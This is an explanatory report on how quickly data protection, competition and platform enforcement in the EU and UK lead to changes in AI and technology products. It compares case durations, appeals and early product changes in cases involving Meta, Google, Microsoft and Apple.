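# How quickly regulatory action changes AI products: base rates from data protection, competition and platform enforcement

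## What does it mean for a regulator to change an AI product?

Regulating an AI product, such as a chatbot, an image generator or the assistant inside a messaging app, means applying law to the company that offers it. Rules on personal data, market power and illegal online content already covered technology companies when chatbots arrived, and the EU has since added an act specifically on AI. A public authority can use each of these laws to investigate a company, fine it and, within limits, make it change its products.

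A company can change its product years before a regulator's formal case ends with a decision and, often, a later court judgment. Companies can make such changes at any time and have sometimes done so within days of a regulator's first letter. People often complain that the regulatory process cannot keep up with companies that release new models every few weeks or months, but this complaint conflates the end of the case with the change in the product.

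### Who enforces what

National data protection authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They can fine a company, order it to make its handling of personal data comply with the law, or restrict or ban that handling, temporarily or permanently. Under the one-stop-shop rule, the authority of the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases against it. For many large American technology companies, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

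Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies that dominate a market from abusing that position. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces it alongside national competition authorities, and can prohibit the conduct and fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover. The Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021) treats dominance as unlikely below a 40% market share, so Article 102 probably doesn't apply to many young AI companies.

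The Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids that argument over dominance because the European Commission designates certain companies as "gatekeepers" for particular services, such as app stores, and those companies must then follow fixed rules. According to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*, the rules cover AI built into a designated service. The same Q&A puts the maximum fine at 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements, and says the Commission can order the sale of part of a business as a last resort.

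The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms and puts the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU population each month. These duties include assessing and reducing the risks that a service creates, and the Commission enforces them. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide turnover and notes that a ban requires, in essence, a refusal to remove illegal content, and also a court's involvement.

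Britain's counterpart is the Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces. Ofcom can require a company to take specific steps and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. If a serious breach continues, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block a site, or to make advertisers and payment companies stop working with it (Ofcom, 2026).

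The EU AI Act is the newest of the six. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists these powers in rising order of severity: requests for documents and access to the model, corrective measures, withdrawal from the market, and fines of €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, and the main duties for "high-risk" systems do not apply until December 2027 and August 2028.

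### The stages of a case

These laws use different terms for largely the same sequence of steps. A case begins with a trigger, which may be a complaint, a first public report of harm, or an investigation opened on the regulator's own initiative. Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) lists whistleblowers, other authorities, press reports and companies' own admissions among the ways the regulator learns of a problem. Many triggers lead to no formal action. Ofcom states that it cannot investigate every potential breach, and it weighs the risk of harm, the strategic value of acting and the staff required before it opens a case.

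The opening is the regulator's formal start to a case, and it can come well after the company first learns of the regulator's concerns. The European Commission's *Template pursuant to Section 3(a) of the ICN Framework* (2026), which explains how the Commission runs competition cases, describes a preliminary phase that normally starts with a request for information or an inspection. A company generally gets at least two weeks to answer a request. The Commission initiates proceedings only if it then decides that the case deserves priority, so it may have been corresponding with the company for months before the public learns of an investigation.

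The regulator then issues provisional findings, which set out what it thinks the company did wrong, and lets the company answer. These are called a statement of objections in competition law, a preliminary finding under the DSA, and a provisional decision under the Online Safety Act. In competition cases, the company can read the non-confidential file, reply in writing and ask for an oral hearing. The European Commission sometimes drops some of its objections in these cases, or the whole case, after the company replies.

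The formal decision is the regulator's final finding, fine or binding order, before any appeal. Cross-border GDPR cases need agreement among several authorities to reach one. The European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national authorities, describes the steps in its *Article 65 FAQ* (2021). The lead authority circulates a draft, and the others have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the Board must settle the dispute, normally within one month, with a further month for complex cases and two more weeks if it cannot reach a two-thirds majority. The lead authority then has up to a month to adopt the final decision.

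With every extension and some weeks for translation, that adds up to roughly five months. The investigation that precedes the draft takes longer, and the GDPR sets no deadline for it. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (2025) will set one of 15 months from the point at which the lead authority confirms that the case is its own, extendable once by up to 12 months. It applies only to complaints lodged, and investigations opened, after 2 April 2027. A late decision will still be valid, but if the lead authority overruns an extended deadline, another country's authority that had warned of a need to act may adopt a provisional measure on its own territory.

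Some cases end with no finding of wrongdoing. In competition cases, a company can offer commitments to change its conduct, which the European Commission can make legally binding without proving an infringement or imposing a fine. The DSA has a similar procedure. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, a provider whose model poses a systemic risk can likewise offer mitigation measures during a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make them binding.

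After a decision, the company can appeal. Challenges to Commission competition decisions go to the EU's General Court, which can annul the decision or cancel, raise or lower the fine. A further appeal to the Court of Justice is limited to points of law. Compliance is the last stage, and it takes time even when the company cooperates. The Commission found the social network X in breach of the DSA in December 2025 but did not accept its plan for fixing two of the faults until 16 July 2026, according to Tech Policy Press's *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*. Accepting the plan does not mean that X has made the changes.

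### Three clocks

Three durations describe how fast a case moves, and all of them start at the trigger:

- the time to the first product change, meaning the first dated change in what users or business customers can do with the product that one can link to regulatory pressure;
- the time to the formal decision;
- the time to the end of appeals.

The product change and the formal decision can come years apart because different people control them. A company can switch off a feature in an afternoon. A regulator has to gather evidence, hear the defence and sometimes persuade its counterparts abroad, and courts have their own backlogs. The company also has reasons to move early, since a quick fix may make the regulator more lenient, reduce bad press and cost little if the feature earned little. Regulators encourage early changes. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with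 "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail. If the dialogue succeeds, the product changes without a formal decision.

A company may also leave its product unchanged until the last court has ruled, if it expects to win or earns a great deal from the disputed feature. Regulators can then issue an interim order, which is a temporary binding order made before they decide whether the company broke the law.

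How quickly a company appears to respond depends on which event we count from. By 15 January 2026, X had told Ofcom that it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. That was three days after Ofcom opened its investigation, ten days after Ofcom first contacted the company, and longer still after the first reports of harm. All of these intervals are correct, but the shortest makes Ofcom look most effective. The date also relies on X's own statement, and X was facing bad publicity as well as pressure from Ofcom, so nobody can say how much of the speed was due to the regulator.

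The measured delay depends on the definition used. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots and other machines that act in the physical world, divides it into an observational lag before a technology's effects become visible, an institutional lag before authorities respond in substance, and a distributive lag before help reaches the people affected. On Liu's definition, a formal regulatory review ends the institutional lag, but a public statement does not. The time to first product change does not end when a review opens, because that alters nothing for users. It can, however, end before any authority has imposed anything, if a company voluntarily edits its product after a regulator's letter.

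### What counts as a changed product

Product changes range from a service disappearing to an extra line of text on a sign-up screen. Most cases end in one of seven outcomes.

| Outcome | What users or business customers notice | How it comes about |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The whole product goes | The company pulls it, alone or at a regulator's demand |
| Blocking by the state | The product exists but people cannot reach it | A court or authority makes internet providers cut access |
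| Removal of a feature | One function goes and the rest stays | The company gives way under pressure or obeys an order |
| New terms or notices | The product works much as before, with a new warning, consent screen, opt-out or age check | The company meets a disclosure duty or answers a complaint |
| Change in one country only | People in one place get a different product from everyone else | A national authority acts, or the company limits its fix to that territory |
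| Delayed launch | The product arrives late, or never | The company holds back, sometimes before any case exists |
| No change | Nothing | The company resists, or the regulator closes the case |

One event can fit two rows. Ofcom says its enforcement has led to new age checks on pornography sites, the use of software that compares files with known child abuse images, and some high-risk sites becoming unavailable from UK internet addresses. A site that shuts out British visitors has withdrawn, but only in one country. Both facts are worth recording, because a figure for "products changed" that counts a cookie-style notice the same as a shutdown is close to useless.

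AI systems are withdrawn more often than the length of formal cases might suggest, at least after something has gone publicly wrong. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026), a study of AI incidents, found some form of recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of them, mostly in reaction to events. That figure includes systems withdrawn for any reason, so it doesn't measure how often regulators succeed. The incidents in the study are also likely to be worse than the average complaint.

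Responsibility is hardest to assign for delayed launches. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026), a study of why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, describes "regulatory flight", where developers avoid regions with stricter rules. Companies sometimes blame EU law when a feature reaches Europe late. The European Commission responds, in the case of the DMA's rules on access for rival products, that the gatekeeper alone decides whether to launch. Both can be right, because the law can permit a launch while making it more expensive.

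Fines get most of the headlines, but they are a poor substitute for any of this. A fine punishes past conduct. In competition cases, the Commission starts from a share of yearly sales of the product concerned and multiplies it by the length of the infringement, while any required change to the product comes from the order to stop. Announced fines may also go unpaid. Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains that its fines fall due only once a court has confirmed them, and that it cannot collect while an appeal is running. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (January 2026) reported that companies had paid about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines from the previous six years, or 0.5%.

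The products behind the unpaid fines may still have changed, because a company can obey an order while it contests the fine. Products also change through commitments that involve no fine, and X announced its restriction on Grok before Ofcom had made any finding against the company.

### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often, or how fast, something has happened in comparable past cases. Suppose a builder who seems honest promises a new kitchen in six weeks, with a plan that looks sensible. Ten neighbours have had kitchens fitted, two of them within six weeks, and the typical wait was eleven weeks. The base rate for finishing within six weeks is two in ten. This is a better starting point for an estimate than the builder's plan, and particular facts, such as a punctual plumber, can then move the estimate up or down.

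The ten neighbours are the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to supply the base rate. Perhaps only four of them live in houses with wiring as old as this one, and none of those four got their kitchen on time. The narrower class is more like this case but provides less evidence, so choosing between the two takes judgment. An eleventh neighbour, whose kitchen is still unfinished after twenty weeks, should also be counted, as an open (censored) case for which only a minimum duration is known.

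A complaint about a chatbot's use of personal data poses the same problem. It could be grouped with all GDPR complaints, with complaints against large technology companies, or with the few cases so far about generative AI. The forecast depends on that choice and on which event is timed, because how long authorities take to reach decisions is weak evidence about how soon a company will change its software. The forecast also needs to correct for a bias in well-known cases, which tend to make product changes look faster and more common than they are. A feature that vanishes after a regulator's letter makes the news with a date attached, while a complaint that leaves the product unchanged may leave no public trace.

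## How long do GDPR complaints take to reach a decision?

An ordinary complaint to a data protection authority usually closes within a year, if it closes at all. A cross-border complaint against a large technology company more often takes three to seven years to reach a formal decision. Complaints about AI products mostly fall into the slower group, because the companies tend to be large and serve the whole EU, and the complaints tend to raise unsettled legal questions.

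### From complaint to final decision

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, noyb, a campaign group run by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, filed complaints against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It argued that the companies relied on "forced consent", although the law requires people to give consent freely. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the dates of the Facebook case.

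People can complain to the authority where they live, where they work or where they think the breach happened, and a non-profit can do it for them. González Fuster, Ausloos and colleagues (2022) explain in *The right to lodge a data protection complaint* that the authority must report on progress or the outcome within three months, and that the complainant can sue if it doesn't. A progress report is enough, so the authority doesn't have to reach a decision in that time. They also found that authorities told people little about what would happen next, and that complaining across a border was much harder than complaining at home.

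If the company has its main base in another country, the authority that received the complaint must identify the lead authority and send it the file. Authorities started 3,813 such procedures between May 2018 and November 2023, according to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) in its *Contribution of the EDPB to the report on the application of the GDPR* (2023). The Facebook complaint reached Ireland's Data Protection Commission quickly.

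The Irish authority then investigated and circulated a draft decision in 2021, roughly three years after the complaint. This was the longest stage. Several other authorities objected, so the Irish authority referred the dispute to the EDPB.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) ruled in December 2022, at least eleven months after the lead authority's draft decision, that Meta had no valid legal basis for using people's data for advertising. The Board has two and a half months to decide, but that period starts only when the file is complete. In each of its first 11 binding decisions, the Board's staff found something missing from the file, and checking it took six weeks on average. The lead authority also had no fixed deadline for answering objections before it referred a dispute to the Board.

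That ruling left part of the complaint open. The Board had also told the Irish authority to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data, but the authority sued the Board for overreach instead. The EU's General Court dismissed the lawsuit on 29 January 2025, six years and eight months after noyb complained.

Disputes of this kind are rare, although they cluster in the biggest cases. Lead authorities circulated 1,436 draft decisions up to November 2023, and 990 of them became final. Over almost the same period the EDPB issued only 11 binding decisions, two of them urgent. Most of the delay must therefore come earlier, while the lead authority investigates or the case waits in a queue. The Irish authority alone wrote 382 of the drafts, more than a quarter, so a backlog there delays people across the EU.

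Authorities blame the backlog of complaints on their workload. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 people at data protection authorities in all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023. Most said that the GDPR obliges them to respond to every complaint, including petty and repetitive ones, and that they lack the time and staff to do so. In the EDPB's survey, 57% of authorities said they were not properly equipped to take part in cross-border procedures.

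Authorities' workload has grown since then. Ireland's Data Protection Commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, 45% more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The regulator says many complainants now use AI to write their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and more complex. Spain's authority received more than 30,000 complaints in 2025, a record, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

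noyb blames a lack of will. In noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), it points out that some authorities' budgets rose by as much as 130% between 2020 and 2024, and that the Dutch authority's rose by 62% without a significant increase in fines. Ireland's record gives the authorities' explanation some support. Its staff roughly doubled, from 145 in 2020 to 295 at the end of 2025, and it concluded 208 cross-border complaints in 2025, up from 145 the year before.

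Even so, it received 315 valid cross-border complaints in the same year, according to *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. That is more than it closed, even counting the 34 it rejected or dismissed. The authority concluded only four large inquiries in 2025, and just one of them, into TikTok, concerned a technology company.

### What the aggregate figures measure

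The best official figures come from the EDPB's 2023 survey, in which twenty authorities reported how long they took on average to close a complaint after receiving it. The averages ranged from 2 months in Spain to 18 in Romania, and half were eight months or less. Ireland's average was five and a half months, much shorter than the Facebook case, because many complaints concern a single unanswered request or an unwanted email.

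These averages exclude open (censored) complaints, however long they have been pending, so they understate the true wait, probably by most at the authorities with the oldest backlogs. They also combine domestic and cross-border complaints.

noyb's count of its own cases has the opposite bias. In noyb's *5 Years of the GDPR* (2023), it reported on more than 800 cases that it had filed. Authorities had not decided 85.9% of them, and more than 58% had waited over 18 months. Only 3.9% had ended in a legal determination. Another 6% or so had ended in a settlement or a withdrawal, and 3.4% in some other way, such as the company leaving the EU market.

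noyb is a complainant, and it campaigns for faster enforcement. It deliberately picks the biggest companies and unsettled points of law, and it files some complaints in bulk, so its figures say little about an ordinary complaint. They are probably a better guide to a complaint against a large AI company, which would have much the same features.

Newer figures suggest some improvement. noyb had 460 pending cases in its latest annual report, compared with the roughly 690 undecided cases implied by its 2023 percentages, though noyb doesn't say how the others ended. The Irish authority had concluded 82% of the cross-border complaints it had received as lead authority since 2018, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025).

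The EU's one-stop-shop procedure produced 572 final decisions in 2025, according to the EDPB's annual report for that year. That is about three times the yearly rate of the first five and a half years. Some of the increase may come from settlements rather than findings against companies. The Irish authority alone submitted 163 amicable resolutions through the procedure in 2025, 41% more than in 2024.

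Campaigners most often quote the share of cases that end in a fine. noyb calculated an average of 1.3% from the EDPB's statistics for 2018 to 2023. Slovakia had the highest share at 6.84%, while Ireland was at 0.26% and the Netherlands at 0.03%. The underlying counts are official, but they alone don't support noyb's conclusion that the authorities are failing. Authorities can act without fining anyone, and FRA's interviewees said many complaints are trivial or unfounded.

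A high fine rate is also a poor measure of changed products. Slovakia issued 542 fines in 2025 worth €468,953, an average of less than €900 each, while France and Ireland accounted for nearly 90% of the total value of fines across all countries, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance*.

### Eight cases with dates

None of the cases in this table concerns generative AI. Most come from noyb's annual report, which tends to feature long disputes with well-known companies, so the table is not representative of GDPR complaints in general.

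| Case | Trigger | Formal decision | Time | What the product did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, "forced consent" | noyb complaint, May 2018 | EDPB binding decision, December 2022 | About 4½ years | In 2023 Meta began to offer a choice between tracking and paying |
| Meta, data transfers to the US | Schrems's complaint, about 2013 | €1.2 billion Irish fine, May 2023 | About 10 years | Nothing visible at issue; the case concerned where the data goes |
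| TikTok, data transfers to China | Irish inquiry, September 2021 | €530 million Irish fine and orders, April 2025 | About 3½ years | A second inquiry followed within months |
| YouTube, access to personal data | noyb complaint, January 2019 | Austrian order, August 2025 | Over 6½ years | The order covers one user's data |
| Vanity Fair, cookies | noyb complaint, December 2019 | €750,000 French fine, November 2025 | Almost 6 years | noyb reports no dated change |
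| Google, adverts in Gmail | noyb complaint, 2022 | €325 million French fine, 2025 | Over 3 years | Google had made cookies easier to refuse by late 2023 |
| FAZ and t-online, "pay or okay" | noyb complaints, August 2021 | None | Open after more than 4 years | noyb reports no change |
| KSV1870, automated credit scores | noyb complaint, August 2024 | Austrian ban, 2025 | Under 17 months | The ban covers one person's data |

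The median time to a decision in the seven decided cases was about four and a half years. The credit-scoring case was the quickest. It had the advantage that the company and the authority were both Austrian, and that the EU's Court of Justice had already held in 2023, in a case about a German agency, that this kind of scoring was unlawful. Legal difficulty doesn't explain all of the delay. The YouTube complaint was only about whether Google had given a user all of his data, which noyb calls a simple question, but it took longer than any other case here except Meta's transfers.

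Suing the company avoids the cross-border procedure but isn't reliably faster. Schrems took Meta to court in Austria in 2014 over access to his own data and won a final ruling in December 2025.

The last column lists few redesigned products. Two of the orders cover a single person. The TikTok decision included orders as well as a fine, but the Irish authority soon opened another inquiry because TikTok had found some European users' data on servers in China. Meta did change its product for users by offering a choice between tracking and paying, but the European Commission has since found that approach unlawful too.

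The clearest link between a decision and a product change is at *Der Standard*, an Austrian newspaper that asked readers to accept all tracking or buy a subscription. Austria's data protection authority ruled in 2023 that readers must be able to agree to some uses of their data and refuse others. A court upheld the ruling in August 2025, and the newspaper now offers that choice.

Products can also change before a decision, or without one. According to the French authority, Google's sign-up process for Gmail made cookies too hard to refuse until October 2023, about two years before the fine. *101 complaints overview* (noyb, 2023) covers noyb's 101 complaints about websites that used Google or Meta tools and so sent visitors' data to the US. By August 2023, 73 were still pending and noyb had won 12 in whole or in part. Authorities had dropped another ten without a finding, mostly because the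 website had stopped using the tools.

A count of decisions would miss those ten, although most of the websites had done what noyb wanted. Some may have removed the tools for unrelated reasons. In *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025), noyb complains that the Austrian authority drops cases like these on a large scale when a company complies at the last minute, sometimes after years of dispute. Companies learn from this that they can wait, but it also means that a case can change a product without producing a decision.

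A decision also does not guarantee a change. Clearview AI, an American company that sells searches of a database of faces, has ignored European fines of roughly €100 million and several bans.

### Deadlines from 2027

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union responded to these delays with the regulation *laying down additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025), which sets a time limit for nearly every step of GDPR enforcement that had none.

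| Step | Under the GDPR alone | Under the new regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the complaint to the presumed lead authority | No fixed limit | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that the case is its own | No fixed limit | 6 weeks |
| Investigate and circulate a draft decision | No fixed limit | 15 months, extendable by up to 12; 12 months for simple cases |
| Other authorities object | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
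| Revise the draft or refer the dispute to the EDPB | No fixed limit | 3 months |
| EDPB checks the file | No fixed limit | 4 weeks |
| EDPB decides | 1 month, or up to 2½ | The same |
| Lead authority adopts the final decision | 1 month, after an EDPB ruling only | 1 month in every case |

If nobody objects to the draft, these limits add up to about 20 months from complaint to final decision. A case that uses the full extension and then goes to the EDPB could take a little over three years, or longer if the lead authority revises its draft first. Both would be shorter than the Facebook case.

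The regulation also creates a shortcut for complaints about individual rights, such as the right to access one's own data. If the authority has evidence that the company has ended the breach, it can treat the complaint as having no further purpose, and the complainant has four weeks to object. This gives companies more reason to fix problems early, and it will probably increase the number of cases in which a product changes without a ruling on whether the company broke the law.

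The new rules apply from 2 April 2027. Cases already open on that date keep the old procedure, but the new time limits apply to any dispute that an authority refers to the EDPB after it. A complaint filed in the first week would need a draft decision by about October 2028, or October 2029 with the extension. The regulation doesn't cover purely domestic cases, as the law firm Matheson notes in *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*.

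According to CADE Project's *EU adopts new procedural rules to streamline cross-border GDPR enforcement*, supporters expect binding deadlines and common rules on which complaints are admissible to speed up investigations. The EDPB backed the reform when it was proposed because it wanted authorities to reach agreement earlier in a case, though it also asked for changes.

noyb objected that the proposal had excessively long deadlines and overly complex procedures, and that it largely shut complainants out. Parliament and the Council restored some of the complainants' rights, but noyb still expects the result may be "more confusion and complexity" instead of faster cases.

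Austria gives some reason to doubt that authorities are slow because they have no binding deadline. Its law already requires a decision within six months, but Schrems says he has never seen the authority meet that limit; three years or more is common even for a complaint about an illegal cookie banner.

A late decision will still be valid, but the new deadlines may carry some weight in court. When a complainant sues an authority for inaction, the judge will have to consider whether the authority missed its deadline for a draft or final decision. The complainant against FAZ and t-online, two German news sites, had no such deadline to cite and waited almost four years before suing the two authorities responsible. Both lawsuits are still pending, so a stronger right to sue may not lead to a quick decision.

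The regulation also requires the EDPB to publish the average duration of concluded cross-border cases each year. The early figures will need careful reading because they will leave out open cases, and only the quickest cases under the new rules will have finished by then.

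## How long do competition cases take, and what changes when they end?

An EU competition case against a large company takes about five years on average to reach a formal decision, and appeals can add seven or eight more. GDPR cases against big technology companies are about as slow. But products have changed more quickly once a competition decision arrived. In its two best-known cases, Google changed its services within about four months of the fine, though its appeals continued for years.

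### The average case

The European Commission has no legal deadline when it investigates a company for abusing a dominant position. In July 2025 it opened a consultation on changing its procedural rules, which are more than 20 years old and were written when most evidence was on paper. Paul, Weiss' *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency* (2025), a law firm's note on the consultation, puts the average investigation at five years. The firm warns that a decision in a fast-moving digital market can be obsolete by the time it arrives. It expects any reform to take several years because new legislation is needed.

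That average covers illegal agreements between companies as well as abuse of dominance. For abuse cases alone, *EU enforcement policy on abuse of dominance* (Dethmers and Blondeel, 2017) gives an average of 61 months for the period from June 2004 to December 2015. The count starts at the first step that the Commission's decision mentions, such as a complaint, an inspection or a questionnaire, because the formal opening can come much later. The slowest case, against Coca-Cola, took nine years, about eight of them before the formal opening.

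The Commission usually sends the statement of objections late in a case. An infringement decision follows an average of 17.8 months later, which suggests that the earlier stages take more than three years. Dethmers and Blondeel say that the company often learns what the Commission objects to only at a meeting shortly before the statement arrives.

This makes an early fix harder. A company may not know which conduct to stop, and stopping may look like an admission of guilt. But the fine grows with the length of the infringement, so a company that carries on will pay more if it loses.

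The European Court of Auditors, in *The Commission's EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020), found a shorter average of about four years for antitrust cases, with a median of 3.8 years and a maximum of about eight. At least part of the difference arises because the auditors counted from the date the Commission registered a case, usually once it had enough evidence for a preliminary investigation. Their figure also includes cartels.

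The auditors blamed some of the delay on the companies. Some companies repeatedly asked for more time, answered requests for information four to eight months late (a year and a half in the worst cases), or offered commitments that would not have solved the problem.

The auditors found that formal proceedings in the cases they sampled led to a prohibition or to commitments that dealt with the Commission's concerns. But the Commission could act only after a problem had appeared, which in digital markets "may be too late", and by then some competitors might have left the market. The auditors also found that the Commission did not regularly check whether its decisions had worked, so there is little official evidence on what they achieved.

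Some cases end without a decision. Dethmers and Blondeel counted seven abandoned cases among 50 over 16 years, or 14%. In *The Curious Case of the European Commission's Missing Antitrust Jurisprudence*, Heim later counted 21 among the roughly 100 cases the Commission opened between May 2004 and May 2024, or about 20%. Heim had worked on two of the abandoned cases, but his count comes from the Commission's public database.

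About half of those 21 cases ended for lack of evidence. In the rest, the company had changed its conduct or settled with the complainants, or the problem had been resolved in some other way. The drug company Boehringer, for example, agreed in 2011 to remove the patent obstacles that were blocking a rival's product, and the Commission closed the case. As with noyb's website complaints, a count of formal decisions would not include that result.

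The 20% applies only to cases that the Commission has formally opened. The Commission publishes no statistics on the complaints it rejects before that point, so the chance that a new complaint will lead to a decision is lower than 80% by an unknown amount.

### Google Shopping

In November 2009, Foundem, a small British price-comparison website, complained that Google was pushing it down the search results while giving Google's own shopping service a prominent place. Other complaints followed, and the Commission opened formal proceedings on 30 November 2010.

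The Commission first tried to settle. Google offered three sets of commitments, and in February 2014 Joaquín Almunia, then competition commissioner, was ready to accept the third. Google's rivals objected, and he dropped the plan that September. His successor, Margrethe Vestager, sent a statement of objections in April 2015 and a supplementary one in July 2016.

On 27 June 2017, six years and seven months after formally opening the case, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to treat rival comparison services equally. Paul, Weiss says the case took more than seven years, which is consistent with counting from the first complaint.

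Google met the deadline. From late September 2017, it ran its shopping service as a separate unit that had to bid against rivals for places in the box of product adverts above the search results. The General Court rejected almost all of Google's appeal on 10 November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed the rest on 10 September 2024, nearly 14 years after the formal opening. The product change came seven years before the appeals ended, and the investigation accounted for almost all of the wait for it.

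There is good evidence that the change came too late for some rivals. Foundem's founders closed the site in 2016, the year before the fine. In 2017, the Commission found that traffic to certain rival sites had suddenly fallen by 85% in Britain and up to 92% in Germany, while traffic to Google's own service had grown 45-fold in Britain since the abuse began there. In November 2025, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €572 million in damages to two German price-comparison companies, Idealo and Producto. Google said it would appeal.

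It is less clear whether the 2017 change helped the rivals that survived. Google said in September 2024 that its approach had worked for seven years and generated billions of clicks for more than 800 comparison services. According to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*, it told a tribunal in 2026 that it had acted to end the anticompetitive practices. The clicks are weak evidence of recovery, because most of them take the shopper straight to a merchant rather than a comparison site.

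In July 2026, the European Commission reached a less favourable view under a different law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Its decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), listed comparison shopping among the services that Google still ranked more favourably than those of its competitors. The DMA bans such favouritism without requiring proof that it harms competition, so the decision doesn't establish that Google had disobeyed the 2017 order.

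Google had also argued throughout the case that shoppers were moving to Amazon and other marketplaces. If so, some comparison sites would have declined even with an earlier order. The record isn't enough to separate the two causes, but a remedy can't help a site that has already closed, whatever the reason.

### Google Android

The Android case was similar. The Commission received a first complaint about Google's phone software in March 2013 and opened proceedings on 15 April 2015. In July 2018 it fined Google €4.34 billion, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search app and Chrome browser if they wanted its app store.

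Google had until late October 2018 to comply. It then began licensing the search app and the browser separately in Europe, and charging phone makers there a fee for its package of other apps, including the app store. From 2020, people setting up a new Android phone there could also choose their default search engine from a list. Google at first auctioned places on that list to rivals, but dropped the auction in 2021.

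Google had also paid some large phone makers and mobile networks to install only its search app, but this practice ended earlier. According to the Commission, Google began to relax the condition in 2013, after the Commission started looking into it, and had effectively stopped by 2014, a year before the case formally opened and four years before the decision.

The General Court reduced the European Commission's fine on Google to €4.125 billion in 2022. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's remaining appeal on 2 July 2026, as Willkie's *CJEU upholds European Commission's €4.1 billion fine on Google for anticompetitive practices* (2026) reports. By then, more than 13 years had passed since the first complaint.

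### Microsoft Teams and negotiated endings

Microsoft avoided both a fine and an appeal. Slack, a workplace chat company, complained in 2020 that Microsoft was bundling its rival product, Teams, with Office. The Commission opened formal proceedings three years later, in July 2023. That October, Microsoft began selling cheaper versions of its office suites without Teams in Europe.

According to Setari and Siragusa, two lawyers writing in *Competition Stories*, the Commission thought the change insufficient and sent a statement of objections in June 2024. Microsoft then offered a clearly lower price for the suites without Teams, repeated chances for existing customers to switch, and better technical connections for competing services. The Commission accepted these commitments in September 2025 without finding that Microsoft had broken the law.

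Microsoft therefore made its first product change about three months after the opening, but more than three years after Slack complained.

Negotiation doesn't generally lead to a faster decision. Dethmers and Blondeel found that when the Commission had already sent objections, a decision to accept commitments took 25.5 months on average, compared with 17.8 for an infringement decision. In Google Shopping, failed talks took up much of the time before the fine. The averages may partly reflect which cases end in late settlements, and the Teams case took less than 15 months.

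Settling saves time at the end of a case, because a company that has written its own commitments has little reason to challenge them in court. The appeals in the two Google cases, by contrast, took more than seven years each. Settlements are also common. Cullen International (2026), a research firm, counted five infringement decisions and five settlements in 2025 in European antitrust cases against the big American technology companies.

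### Is the Digital Markets Act faster?

The DMA should shorten cases because the Commission doesn't have to define a market or prove dominance and harm. The Commission must try to decide within 12 months of opening a case, but there is no penalty for missing that target. Google, Apple and Meta had to comply from 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened investigations into all three on 25 March.

The European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million on 23 April 2025, about a month over its 12-month target. It fined Meta over the choice the company introduced in 2023 between accepting tracking and paying. Meta had added a free version with less personalised adverts in November 2024, five months before the decision, and later agreed to offer users a further choice from January 2026.

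Apple's case was about its rules on app developers telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. Apple announced looser rules in August 2024, after the Commission's preliminary findings, and changed its fees again in June 2025, just before it would have risked further penalties. TechSpot's *Apple appeals 580 million EU fine* (the sum is in dollars) reported that the new structure cut Apple's maximum share from 30% to about 20%. Apple said the EU had forced it to make the terms confusing, and it appealed.

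The Google investigation took more than twice as long. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), the company received preliminary findings on 19 March 2025 and two decisions on 23 July 2026. One fined it €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, and the other €430 million for restricting app developers on Google Play.

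| Case | Formal opening | Formal decision | Months between them | Early product changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping | November 2010 | June 2017 | 79 | September 2017 |
| Google Android | April 2015 | July 2018 | 39 | Payment terms from 2013; app licences in October 2018 |
| Microsoft Teams | July 2023 | September 2025 | 26 | October 2023 |
| Apple, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | Announced in August 2024; new fees in June 2025 |
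| Meta, DMA | March 2024 | April 2025 | 13 | November 2024 |
| Google Search, DMA | March 2024 | July 2026 | 28 | September 2026 |

The DMA cases were faster overall, though Google's took slightly longer than the Teams case. Counting from the formal opening understates how long the older cases took, because it leaves out preliminary stages that lasted months or years. The Commission opened the DMA investigations 18 days after the rules took effect.

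Google's case took longer than Apple's and Meta's at both stages. The Commission took about three months to send preliminary findings to Apple and Meta, but almost 12 to send them to Google. It then took another 16 months to decide Google's case, compared with about ten for the other two. Those 16 months are close to the 17.8-month average for older competition cases, so in Google's case the DMA saved time mainly before the findings.

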